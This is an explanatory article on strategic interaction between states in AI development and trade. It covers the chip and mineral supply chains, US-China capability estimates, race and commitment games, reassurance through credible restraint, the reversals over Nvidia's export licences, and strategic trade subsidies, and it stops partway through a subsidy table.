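# Strategic interaction between states in AI development and trade

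## The states, the goods they trade and the basic games

States interact strategically in AI development and trade because each government's best policy depends on what other governments do. Governments decide how much to subsidise chip factories, which technologies their firms may sell abroad, and whether to speed up or slow down their AI laboratories. Economists and political scientists analyse these decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Most of the literature is about the United States and China, which are far ahead of every other country in AI. But neither can build the most advanced systems from its own resources, so Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also matter a good deal.

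### The supply chain

An AI model is a program, such as the one behind a chatbot, that has learned from large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together, and serving it to millions of users takes more. These chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute. Governments fight over compute more than over data or talent because chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and a government can stop a shipment.

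The chain starts with the machines that make chips. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The other top-five toolmakers are three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Japan's Tokyo Electron. China cannot buy EUV machines because of controls dating from the first Trump administration, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee. Chinese factories instead pass each wafer several times through older-generation machines, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest.

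Most AI chip designers do not own factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The largest by far is TSMC of Taiwan, which had 75% of the pure-foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry. *The Global Microchip Conflict*, from the Indian think tank ORF, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips above 90%. Japan supplies many of the materials used in chipmaking.

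An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Two South Korean firms dominate this market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share at 50% and Samsung's at 33% in the second quarter of 2026, with the American firm Micron at 18%.

American companies design and own most of the finished hardware. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

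China's strength lies in minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in lasers, radar and power electronics. The United States has recovered none of its own since 1987 (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*, US Geological Survey). Although American imports were worth only about $15 million in 2025, Beijing banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 because it has no effective substitute in many defence uses. Beijing lifted the ban for a year in November 2025, just after the two governments agreed a trade truce.

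Rare earths are a group of metals that manufacturers need for the strong permanent magnets in motors, robots and weapons. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*, puts China's share at around 60% of mining for magnet rare earths, more than 90% of refining and almost 95% of magnet production. Two decades ago China made only about half of the world's magnets.

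### Where the two powers stand in late 2026

American models lead Chinese ones. The lead seemed close to vanishing in the summer of 2026 but had widened again by late that year. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of many benchmarks, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had reached third place in the same firm's ranking in July. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

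Analysts often state the gap in months, meaning how long ago the best American model was as good as the Chinese model is now. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April test. Tom's Hardware cites a more recent estimate that another Chinese model is six to seven months behind, and reports that the gap may widen to nine.

Bloomberg Intelligence reached a very different result in October. On the LiveBench benchmark, the top Chinese model scored 81.1 against the leader's 83.4, a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026). The estimates in months are probably the better guide, because a test has little room left to separate the leaders when both score above 80, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Those estimates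 are American, though, and Artificial Analysis had changed its index shortly before November in a way that slightly lowered the Chinese models' relative standing.

The difference in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, because it counts only chips they own and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

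Domestic production will not close the gap soon either. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The main obstacle for now is memory, which South Korea dominates. Toward 2028, it starts to become the performance of each chip, which depends on EUV machines that China cannot buy.

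Spending follows the same pattern. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned about $53 billion over three years, according to Chan. But China has an edge in electricity, and added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. That helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that power cannot replace chips a country does not have.

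### Three games about one choice

In game theory, a player is anyone whose choice affects the result. Treating the United States as one player is a simplification, since its AI companies and its government often want different things. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in each situation it may face; when everyone chooses once and at the same time, the strategy is just the choice. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, counting everything it cares about, including money, security and the risk of accidents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

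Suppose Washington and Beijing each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to speed up their most advanced AI development or restrain it so that safety work can keep pace. In the tables below, each cell lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second, using illustrative numbers. With the following payoffs, the two governments face a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China speeds up |
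|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US speeds up | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains, the United States gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by restraining. If China speeds up, the United States gets 1 by speeding up and 0 by restraining. Speeding up is better by one point either way, so the best choice for the United States doesn't depend on what it believes about China's intentions. The same reasoning holds for China. The only equilibrium is for both to speed up, and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

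The payoff from speeding up alone could fall from 4 to 2, perhaps because leaders come to believe that a lead won in haste is dangerous to the state that holds it, or that the rival will soon copy whatever they build.

| Coordination game | China restrains | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US speeds up | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, because a state that breaks away from it lowers its own payoff from 3 to 2. Mutual racing is an equilibrium too, because a state that restrains alone still gets 0 instead of 1. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, and *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the same payoffs to illustrate it. Each state's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If Washington thinks that Beijing will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth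 3p on average and speeding up is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is the better choice only when p is above one half.

The third game lowers a different payoff in the original prisoner's dilemma. When both states speed up, each gets −1 instead of 1, because an all-out race now looks likely to end in a disaster worse than falling behind.

| Chicken | China restrains | China speeds up |
|---|---|---|
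| US restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US speeds up | 4, 0 | −1, −1 |

Each state wants to speed up while the other restrains, but would restrain if it were sure that the other would speed up. The game has two equilibria in which one state speeds up and the other restrains, and a third in which both choose at random. With these payoffs, each state speeds up half the time in the third equilibrium, so both speed up a quarter of the time.

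Clifton, following Macy and Flache, separates two motives that explain how the games differ. Greed is the gain from speeding up when the other side restrains itself, and fear is the loss from restraining oneself when the other side speeds up. The prisoner's dilemma involves both motives, the coordination game only fear, and chicken only greed. A government that speeds up out of fear alone might stop if it could see that its rival had stopped, but reassurance would not stop a government that would take advantage of its rival's restraint. Observers cannot easily tell from outside which motive is driving a race.

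Payoffs also depend on leaders' beliefs, which can be vague. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer. If no lead is ever enough, the payoff from speeding up stays high whatever the benchmark results.

### Repetition and the order of moves

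States rarely meet only once, and repetition can make restraint rational even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the first game above recurs every year, and each side restrains until the other speeds up, then speeds up for good. Whether this sustains restraint depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a player values next year's payoff relative to this year's. At 0.9, restraining for ever yields 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. Speeding up yields 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for a discounted total of 13, so restraint is better. At 0.2, restraint yields 3.75 and speeding up yields 4.25, so speeding up is better. With these payoffs, the two totals are equal at a discount factor of one third.

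The arrangement depends on each side being able to punish the other later. If both sides know which round is the last, neither has a reason to restrain itself in that round, because no punishment can follow. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start. A state that expects to win a permanent advantage by speeding up is in a similar position, because it does not expect to face the other side on equal terms again.

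The order of moves also matters, and its effect differs from game to game. Suppose the United States chooses first and China sees its choice. In the prisoner's dilemma nothing changes, because China does better by speeding up whatever the United States does. In the coordination game both sides restrain, because the United States knows that China's best reply to restraint is restraint. In chicken the first mover has the advantage. If the United States has already sped up, China gets 0 by restraining and −1 by speeding up, so it restrains. These results assume that the first mover cannot reverse its choice and that the other side can see it. Clifton compares the rush to move first in chicken to a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window, and adds that a driver has less reason to do so if nobody is watching.

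Tables this small don't capture how real governments hide information about their strength, negotiate for years and partly monitor each other. Clifton warns that many interactions need richer models for this reason.

### Two games at once

The United States and China play at least two games, and a move in one is often also a move in the other. One game is about trade and industry. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes its basic move: a country that supplies an input threatens to withhold it unless the buyer meets a demand, and the buyer complies if losing the input would hurt more than complying. The threat is strongest when the input is a choke point, meaning that one state or group of states controls it and it has no close substitute. EUV machines and gallium are both choke points.

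The other game is about advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Specialists disagree about its payoffs. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which no state knows how close its rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage argues that speed is itself the danger, because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners. The two governments may also have different goals. According to Chan, Chinese policymakers care less about reaching AGI than about spreading AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, although some Chinese companies talk of AGI as a goal.

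Chip sales connect the trade game to the capability game. When a Chinese buyer purchases an Nvidia chip, both sides gain from the trade, but the American lead in capability narrows. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Suppose Washington values the trade at 2 and the lost lead at −3. It refuses the sale because the sale is worth −1 to it overall. If Beijing looks only at the trade game, it sees Washington giving up 2 points to hurt China.

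The capability game also affects the trade game. American controls meant to protect a lead in capability have pushed Beijing to build its own chip industry. Chan reports that Chinese chips took nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. The trade game also repeats more often than the capability game. Firms trade chips and minerals every month, so a state that breaks a bargain soon faces retaliation. In the capability game, one side may gain a lead that the other can never close, and the threat of later punishment would then do less to deter either side.

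## How a state makes a threat or a promise believable

Governments act on what they expect other governments to do, so a government gains if others believe its threats and promises. Game theorists call a threat or promise credible if its maker would still want to carry it out when the time came. Many threats and promises are not credible. A government that threatens to cut off chip sales would reduce its own firms' revenue by following through, and a government that promises not to misuse a lead in AI may want to break the promise once it has the lead.

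Words alone do little to make a threat or promise believable. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon explains that a state unwilling to fight has as much reason to claim that it will fight as a state that means it, so a rival learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected such warnings whether or not Russia meant to fight, and this one barely changed their minds. A rival learns something from a signal only if a less determined state might not want to send it, usually because sending it would do that state too much harm.

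### Giving up options

Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a player can become stronger by giving up some of its own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows that the buyer would go higher, so she doesn't believe him when he says $16,000 is his limit. The buyer then makes a legally binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. He would refuse any price above $16,000, so a seller who would rather sell at that price than keep the house has to accept it.

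The buyer's bet has to be visible and irreversible, like a first move in chicken. The seller might get around it by paying the third person a small sum to release the buyer. The tactic also fails if the seller has already made a similar bet not to go below $19,000, because then there is no sale, although both would gain from one. Schelling thought this a serious danger when the two sides bargain by letter, since each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives. Governments that make public vows at the same time run the same risk.

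A government can make a threat or promise believable by making it hard or damaging for itself to back down. In an example from Schelling, Congress fixes the position of American negotiators by statute. If foreign governments can see that Congress won't meet again in time to change the statute, they have little reason to press for more. Leaders can also make public pledges that would embarrass them if they backed down, or sign treaties with many allies, so that abandoning one would make the rest doubt their own treaties. These methods, which political scientists call tying one's hands, penalize the government only if it breaks its word.

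Sinking costs means spending money that the government will not get back whatever it does later. Mobilising troops is the usual example, and subsidising a chip factory works in a similar way. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compared sinking costs with tying hands, which means making it harder to back down later, in a game where a state tries to convince a challenger that it will fight. Leaders did better on average by tying their hands, even though this created a greater risk of war. Slantchev points out that military moves usually do both, because mobilising an army is expensive and makes retreat harder.

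A government can also delegate the decision. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The seller gains nothing by arguing, because the agent cannot pay more. An agent may also have stronger reasons to stand firm than the party it represents. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than one of its customers can, because it has a reputation to protect in later claims. In the extreme case, a government hands the decision to a machine, as in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, where a computer automatically sets off a doomsday device if an enemy attacks.

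Governments may make binding commitments less often than the theory suggests. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, examined the main crises of the Cold War and concluded that leaders avoid tying their hands because doing so could drag them into a war they don't want. They make flexible commitments instead. If Reiter is right, governments will also want to keep the power to reverse their AI policies, even where a binding rule would persuade a rival more.

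### Why a promise fails when power is shifting

States' inability to make binding promises does the most harm when one of them is about to become much stronger. Fearon showed in 1995 that this inability can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other and know that war would make both worse off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) extended the argument and traced such wars to large, rapid shifts in power.

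Suppose that two states, A and B, divide benefits worth 1 a year, such as territory or influence. B has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today, but A is growing stronger and from next year would have a 0.7 chance of winning. The winner of a war takes all the benefits permanently, but the fighting destroys a fifth of their value. If B attacks now, B can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year and A can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Both would prefer a permanent even split to war now, because it would give each of them 0.5 a year.

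But A can't be trusted to keep to the even split. Next year it could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year from a war, so it will demand at least that much and leave B with at most 0.44. A can try to prevent war by letting B have everything this year. This is enough unless B's discount factor, the weight it puts on next year relative to this year, is above about 0.93. In that case, one good year does not make up for the permanent loss, and B attacks now.

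Under Powell's condition for patient states, the declining state attacks if the coming shift in power, multiplied by the share of the benefits that would survive a war, is larger than the share that war would destroy. Here the shift is 0.3 and war would destroy 0.2 of the benefits, leaving 0.8. The product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2, so B attacks. If war destroyed 0.25 instead, the product would be 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, which is less than 0.25, and B would keep the peace.

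In this account B fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, not a later attack by A. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia had grown. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself, since they at first hoped that Russia would back down.

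A rising state can make its promise not to exploit its new strength believable by giving some of that strength away. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were sometimes willing to let others make compensating gains. This is harder when the concession is a source of power, as territory often is and advanced AI chips may be, because the recipient can use it to demand more later. Fearon found that two states can avoid war even then if each small concession shifts power only slightly. Powell showed that a sudden shift in power can make war rational, although the shift has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed share of the benefits. A lead in AI that built up slowly would therefore leave more room for bargaining than one that arrived all at once.

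### How sure the rival has to be

In Fearon's and Powell's models, each state knows exactly what the other wants, but a government watching a foreign AI programme does not. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leading state abused its power, and would lose 30 by using force to prevent it. If the rival thinks abuse has a 20% chance of happening, it expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 40%, it expects to lose 40 by waiting, so it attacks. The threshold is 30%, the loss from using force divided by the loss from abuse.

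Patell and Guest (2026) use this rule in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which analyzes how the United States could reassure its rivals. They are concerned with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for a state to get its way in every area and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will necessarily make this possible, but a rival might attack first if it feared that another state would gain such an advantage.

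The rule assumes that an attack is sure to work. If an attack had only a 50% chance of success, the rival would lose 30 by attacking and still face half the danger, so it would attack only if it thought the chance of abuse was above 60%.

The rival's estimate of the chance of abuse also depends on whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival puts these probabilities at 80%, 75% and 60%. Multiplied together, they give a 36% chance of abuse, which is enough for the rival to attack. If American reassurances lower the last figure to 40%, the chance of abuse falls to 24% and the rival waits, although it still thinks there is a substantial chance that the United States would break its word. This is why Patell and Guest think restraint could work in practice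 even if no promise is fully convincing.

### The signalling game

Patell and Guest study these promises in a game between a leading state, which they call A, and a rival, B. The leader is one of two types. A restrained leader gains nothing by abusing a decisive advantage, while an aggressive leader gains a lot. The game has four steps:

1. The leader learns its type. The rival knows only how likely each type is.
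2. The leader chooses a signal, such as a pledge with a penalty for breaking it.
3. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If it attacks, the game ends.
4. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains the decisive advantage and decides whether to abuse it.

The table gives illustrative payoffs, with 80 for the aggressive leader's gain from abuse and the same costs of 30 and 100 as in the earlier example.

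| Outcome | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Peace, and no abuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Peace, then abuse | 0 minus any penalty | 80 minus any penalty | −100 |

Suppose that the leader ties its hands with a pledge, and that an aggressive leader would gain 80 from abuse. If the penalty for breaking the pledge is 50, an aggressive leader still gains 30, so the pledge isn't believable. If the penalty is at least as large as the gain from abuse, even an aggressive leader has nothing to gain, and the rival can safely wait.

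The pledge protects the rival by changing what an aggressive leader would later want to do. It doesn't reveal which type of leader the rival faces, because restrained and aggressive leaders both make it to avoid an attack. A signal would reveal the leader's type only if it required a sacrifice that a restrained leader would make and an aggressive leader would not.

A leader cannot prove that it is restrained by paying a sunk cost. A restrained leader would pay up to 30 to prevent an attack, because that is what the attack would cost it. An aggressive leader would pay up to 110, because peace saves it 30 and lets it gain another 80. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Threats usually work the other way, because a determined state will pay more for a signal than a bluffing one. Spending a fixed amount every year, for example on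 maintaining a foreign base, fails for the same reason as a sunk cost.

Patell and Guest find one exception, in which an aggressive leader would rather fight now than hold an advantage without using it, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. If leaving the advantage unused would lower this leader's payoff by at least 30 and the penalty is at least 110, only the restrained leader makes the pledge. But this requires an aggressive leader to accept an immediate war that it could have avoided by making the same pledge.

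Refundable deposits are more promising. The leader hands over something valuable and gets it back only if it behaves. The deposit must again be worth at least as much as the gain from abuse, 80 in this example, but it does not depend on anyone being willing to punish the leader later.

Ordinary pledges are weak partly because they rely on others being willing to punish a state that breaks them. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefited. Foreign governments might have no way to punish a state that held a decisive advantage. The gain from abusing that advantage could also be enormous, and a country made rich by AI might hardly notice a penalty that looks ruinous today.

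The leader's type may also change. A restrained government can lose an election, or its members may become more ambitious as the prize gets closer. Patell and Guest calculate that the rival attacks if it puts the chance of such a change above the 30% threshold. This assumes that the newly aggressive leader would abuse its power. A penalty of 80 would deter that leader, just as it would deter one who was aggressive from the start, so a change of type is dangerous mainly if the penalty is too small or the new leaders value abuse more highly. The game also lets the rival only attack or wait, whereas a real rival could speed up its own AI programme instead.

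### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that Washington could begin now, though they think each would probably be too weak alone. Regular diplomacy would let rivals check whether American intentions were changing, but private assurances are easy to give even when they are insincere. Washington could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how AI systems should behave. It could also appoint officials with a record of restraint.

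Their most concrete proposals concern Congress. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could close the gaps in the law that let a president keep covert operations from most of its members. A president who ignored such a law would suffer more political damage. The wording would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations by the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and a fast attack with AI-designed weapons might not count. New rules for such weapons could also backfire by suggesting to rivals that the weapons were nearly ready.

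Other ideas would bind the United States more tightly but are much more speculative. For example, it could keep a large number of its AI chips in a country that it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Because the United States could keep using the chips, they could stay there indefinitely, whereas a government that expected its deposit back on a fixed date could wait until then to break its promise. But the United States might take the chips back by force, and nobody knows how many chips would be enough to make the promise believable.

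It could also build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or systems that automatically lock important American assets if the United States strikes first. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar automatic penalty: a party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In a military version, both sides would have a reason to trick the sensors that trigger the response.

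The strongest guarantee the United States could give would be AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities or reliably refused to use them against other countries. Developers do not yet know how to make such refusals reliable. Rivals would also need proof that the United States had no secret data centres running other systems, as they would for any verified pause in AI development. And a system that refused to help with an attack might still help to build a successor that would not refuse. Patell and Guest say that the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today, and that it is far from obvious it should.

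### The reversals over Nvidia's chips

Washington has made much smaller commitments about which chips it will sell to China, and has changed them several times. In April 2025, the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits. It allowed the sales again three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025).

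The H200, a more powerful chip, followed the same path. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, changed its rules to allow this, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). From 15 January, BIS would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). A presidential proclamation of 14 January also imposed a 25% duty on importing such chips into the United States, which would presumably apply to chips made abroad that pass through the country on their way to China, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises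 License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

BIS approved licences for nearly 879,000 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily (*U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*). Few of the chips had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). In November, about 600,000 were still waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World (*Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*).

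Policy changed again on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips through other countries. A day later Nvidia said it was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

These reversals affected two commitments, one of which was the threat to withhold chips. Beijing has seen that a summit and months of lobbying by a chipmaker can get a restriction lifted, so it has some reason to wait out the next one. But it has also seen Washington stop sales in April 2025 and tighten the rules in November 2026. The threat still looks credible, although Beijing can't be sure how long any restriction will last.

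The damage seems greater to the other commitment, a promise to keep supplying chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had said that the United States wanted to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. That could work only if Chinese firms expected to be able to keep buying. Officials in Beijing, angered by the remark, told firms not to buy the H20, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). The reversals gave Beijing another reason to refuse, though it might well have done so anyway, since it wants its own chip industry and had reason to avoid depending on a rival even if the rival kept its word.

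The case for flexibility is stronger for the H200 than for the H20. Kessler argued in January that export controls should evolve with technology, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), and by November the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best. The new rule also capped sales to China at half the quantity that a company shipped to American customers. The H20 returned after three months, and technology can hardly have changed enough in that time to explain it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, which makes it harder to believe that officials reviewed each case carefully.

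Washington could have had more flexibility and more credibility by announcing in advance when it would loosen its controls, for example once a chip was two generations old. A statute setting that schedule would have bound it more tightly than an agency rule, which took only 36 days to change after Trump's announcement. As Reiter's argument would predict, the administration kept its freedom to decide, which left the policy dependent on personal relationships. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had built a close relationship with Trump but lost his job the week before the rules tightened. No public evidence shows that his departure caused the change, but a Chinese company choosing chips to rely on for years would have good reason to look for another supplier.

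## Investing early to change a rival's choice

Washington rewrote its rules on the H200 in 36 days. A company cannot reverse a decision to build a chip factory so easily once it is built, because the building and machines have few other uses and selling them would recover only part of their cost. Investment is therefore often a stronger commitment than an announcement. If a firm or government has already built enough capacity, a rival may decide that entering the market or expanding in it would be unprofitable. Economists call this pre-emptive investment. They developed the theory for firms in the 1970s and for governments in the 1980s, then applied it to aircraft and memory chips, which have much in common with today's AI chips.

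### How capacity can keep a rival out

Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that established firms deter newcomers by having enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, even if some of it sits idle. Capacity deters entry partly because it is irreversible. Dixit (1979), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, then studied how one established firm's earlier decisions would affect what happened after one possible newcomer entered.

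Suppose the price of a chip is 100 minus the total number sold. Each chip costs 10 to make, 6 for capacity and 4 for running the factory. If an established firm and a newcomer choose their output at the same time, each sells 30 chips at a price of 40 and earns 900. The newcomer must also pay a one-off cost of 800 to enter, which leaves it a profit of 100, so it would enter.

Suppose the established firm builds first. Once it has paid for capacity, it can't recover that money, so an extra chip costs it only 4. Its best output is (96 − q)/2, where q is the newcomer's output, and the newcomer's best output is (90 − Q)/2, where Q is the established firm's output. Both conditions hold when the established firm sells 34 and the newcomer sells 28. The newcomer would then earn 784, which doesn't cover the 800, so it stays out.

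If entry costs 700 instead, the newcomer comes in. The established firm might build capacity for 45 chips and warn that it will sell all 45 even if the newcomer enters. A newcomer that believed the warning would expect to earn only 506, less than the entry cost, and would stay away. But the warning isn't credible, because after entry the established firm would do better to sell 34 and leave the rest of its capacity idle. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from AUEB in Athens, explains that Dixit corrected Spence on this point, since capacity that the firm would not want to use after entry adds nothing to the threat. Moving first still helps a little, because with capacity for 34 chips the established firm earns 952 instead of 900, as the newcomer sells less.

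The example depends on the cost of capacity being sunk. If the firm could resell spare capacity for what it paid, each chip it made would still cost it 10, counting the resale value it gave up, and it would go back to selling 30. The newcomer also has to see the capacity before deciding, and building has to take time. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000), in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, found deterrence effects for this reason in a model where firms choose capacity and then compete on price. In their model, unlike Dixit's, the established firm may hold idle capacity.

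Uncertain demand makes deterrence more expensive, because the established firm has to build enough capacity to discourage entry even if the market turns out larger than expected. A newcomer can also move first, spending money it can't recover to show that it will stay.

### Why a government can do what a firm cannot

When two firms are ready to build at the same time, neither can gain the first mover's advantage just by announcing a high output. A government can give its own firm that advantage by subsidising it. Brander and Spencer (1984), in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, analysed two firms in different countries that make the same product and sell all of it in a third country. The governments set their subsidies before the firms choose how much to sell.

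The argument works only if firms believe the subsidy will last. In an earlier paper on research subsidies, *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, Spencer and Brander (1983) argued that firms might believe this because governments are slow to change established taxes and subsidies and have a reputation to protect across many policies. They added that this reasoning would not hold for a government that simply took orders from a corporation. They also noted that the same model describes investment subsidies, which makes it relevant to chip factories.

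Take the same demand and unit cost as before, with no cost of entry and no firm moving first. Country 1 pays its firm s for each unit it exports. The firm's cost falls to 10 − s, and the two firms' best replies to each other give:

- firm 1's output: 30 + 2s/3
- firm 2's output: 30 − s/3
- price: 40 − s/3

Country 1's gain is its firm's profit minus what taxpayers pay. The subsidy itself cancels out, since the firm receives exactly what taxpayers lose, so the gain is output multiplied by the margin between the price and 10:

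(30 + 2s/3) × (30 − s/3) = 900 + 10s − (2/9)s²

Country 1's gain is largest when 10 − (4/9)s equals zero, at s = 22.5. Firm 1 then sells 45, firm 2 sells 22.5 and the price is 32.5. Country 1 gains 45 × 22.5 = 1,012.5, compared with 900 without a subsidy, while its rival gets 22.5 × 22.5 = 506.25. Firm 1 would also have chosen an output of 45 if it could have committed to it before firm 2 chose. Brander and Spencer proved that, in their model, the best subsidy always leads the firm to produce what it would have produced by committing first.

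Country 1 gains only because the foreign firm, firm 2, sells less. If firm 2 kept selling 30, firm 1's extra output would push the price down and leave country 1 worse off. For the same reason, a subsidy to a firm with no foreign competitor would lose money for the country.

### When both governments subsidise

The other government can make the same calculation. Country 1's best subsidy is (90 − s₂)/4, where s₂ is country 2's subsidy, and country 2's best subsidy is (90 − s₁)/4. Each subsidy is the best response to the other when both are 18. Each firm then sells 36 at a price of 28, and each country gains 18 × 36 = 648. The table shows what happens if each government can pay only 18 or nothing, with country 1's gain first.

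| Export subsidies | Country 2 pays nothing | Country 2 pays 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 pays nothing | 900, 900 | 576, 1,008 |
| Country 1 pays 18 | 1,008, 576 | 648, 648 |

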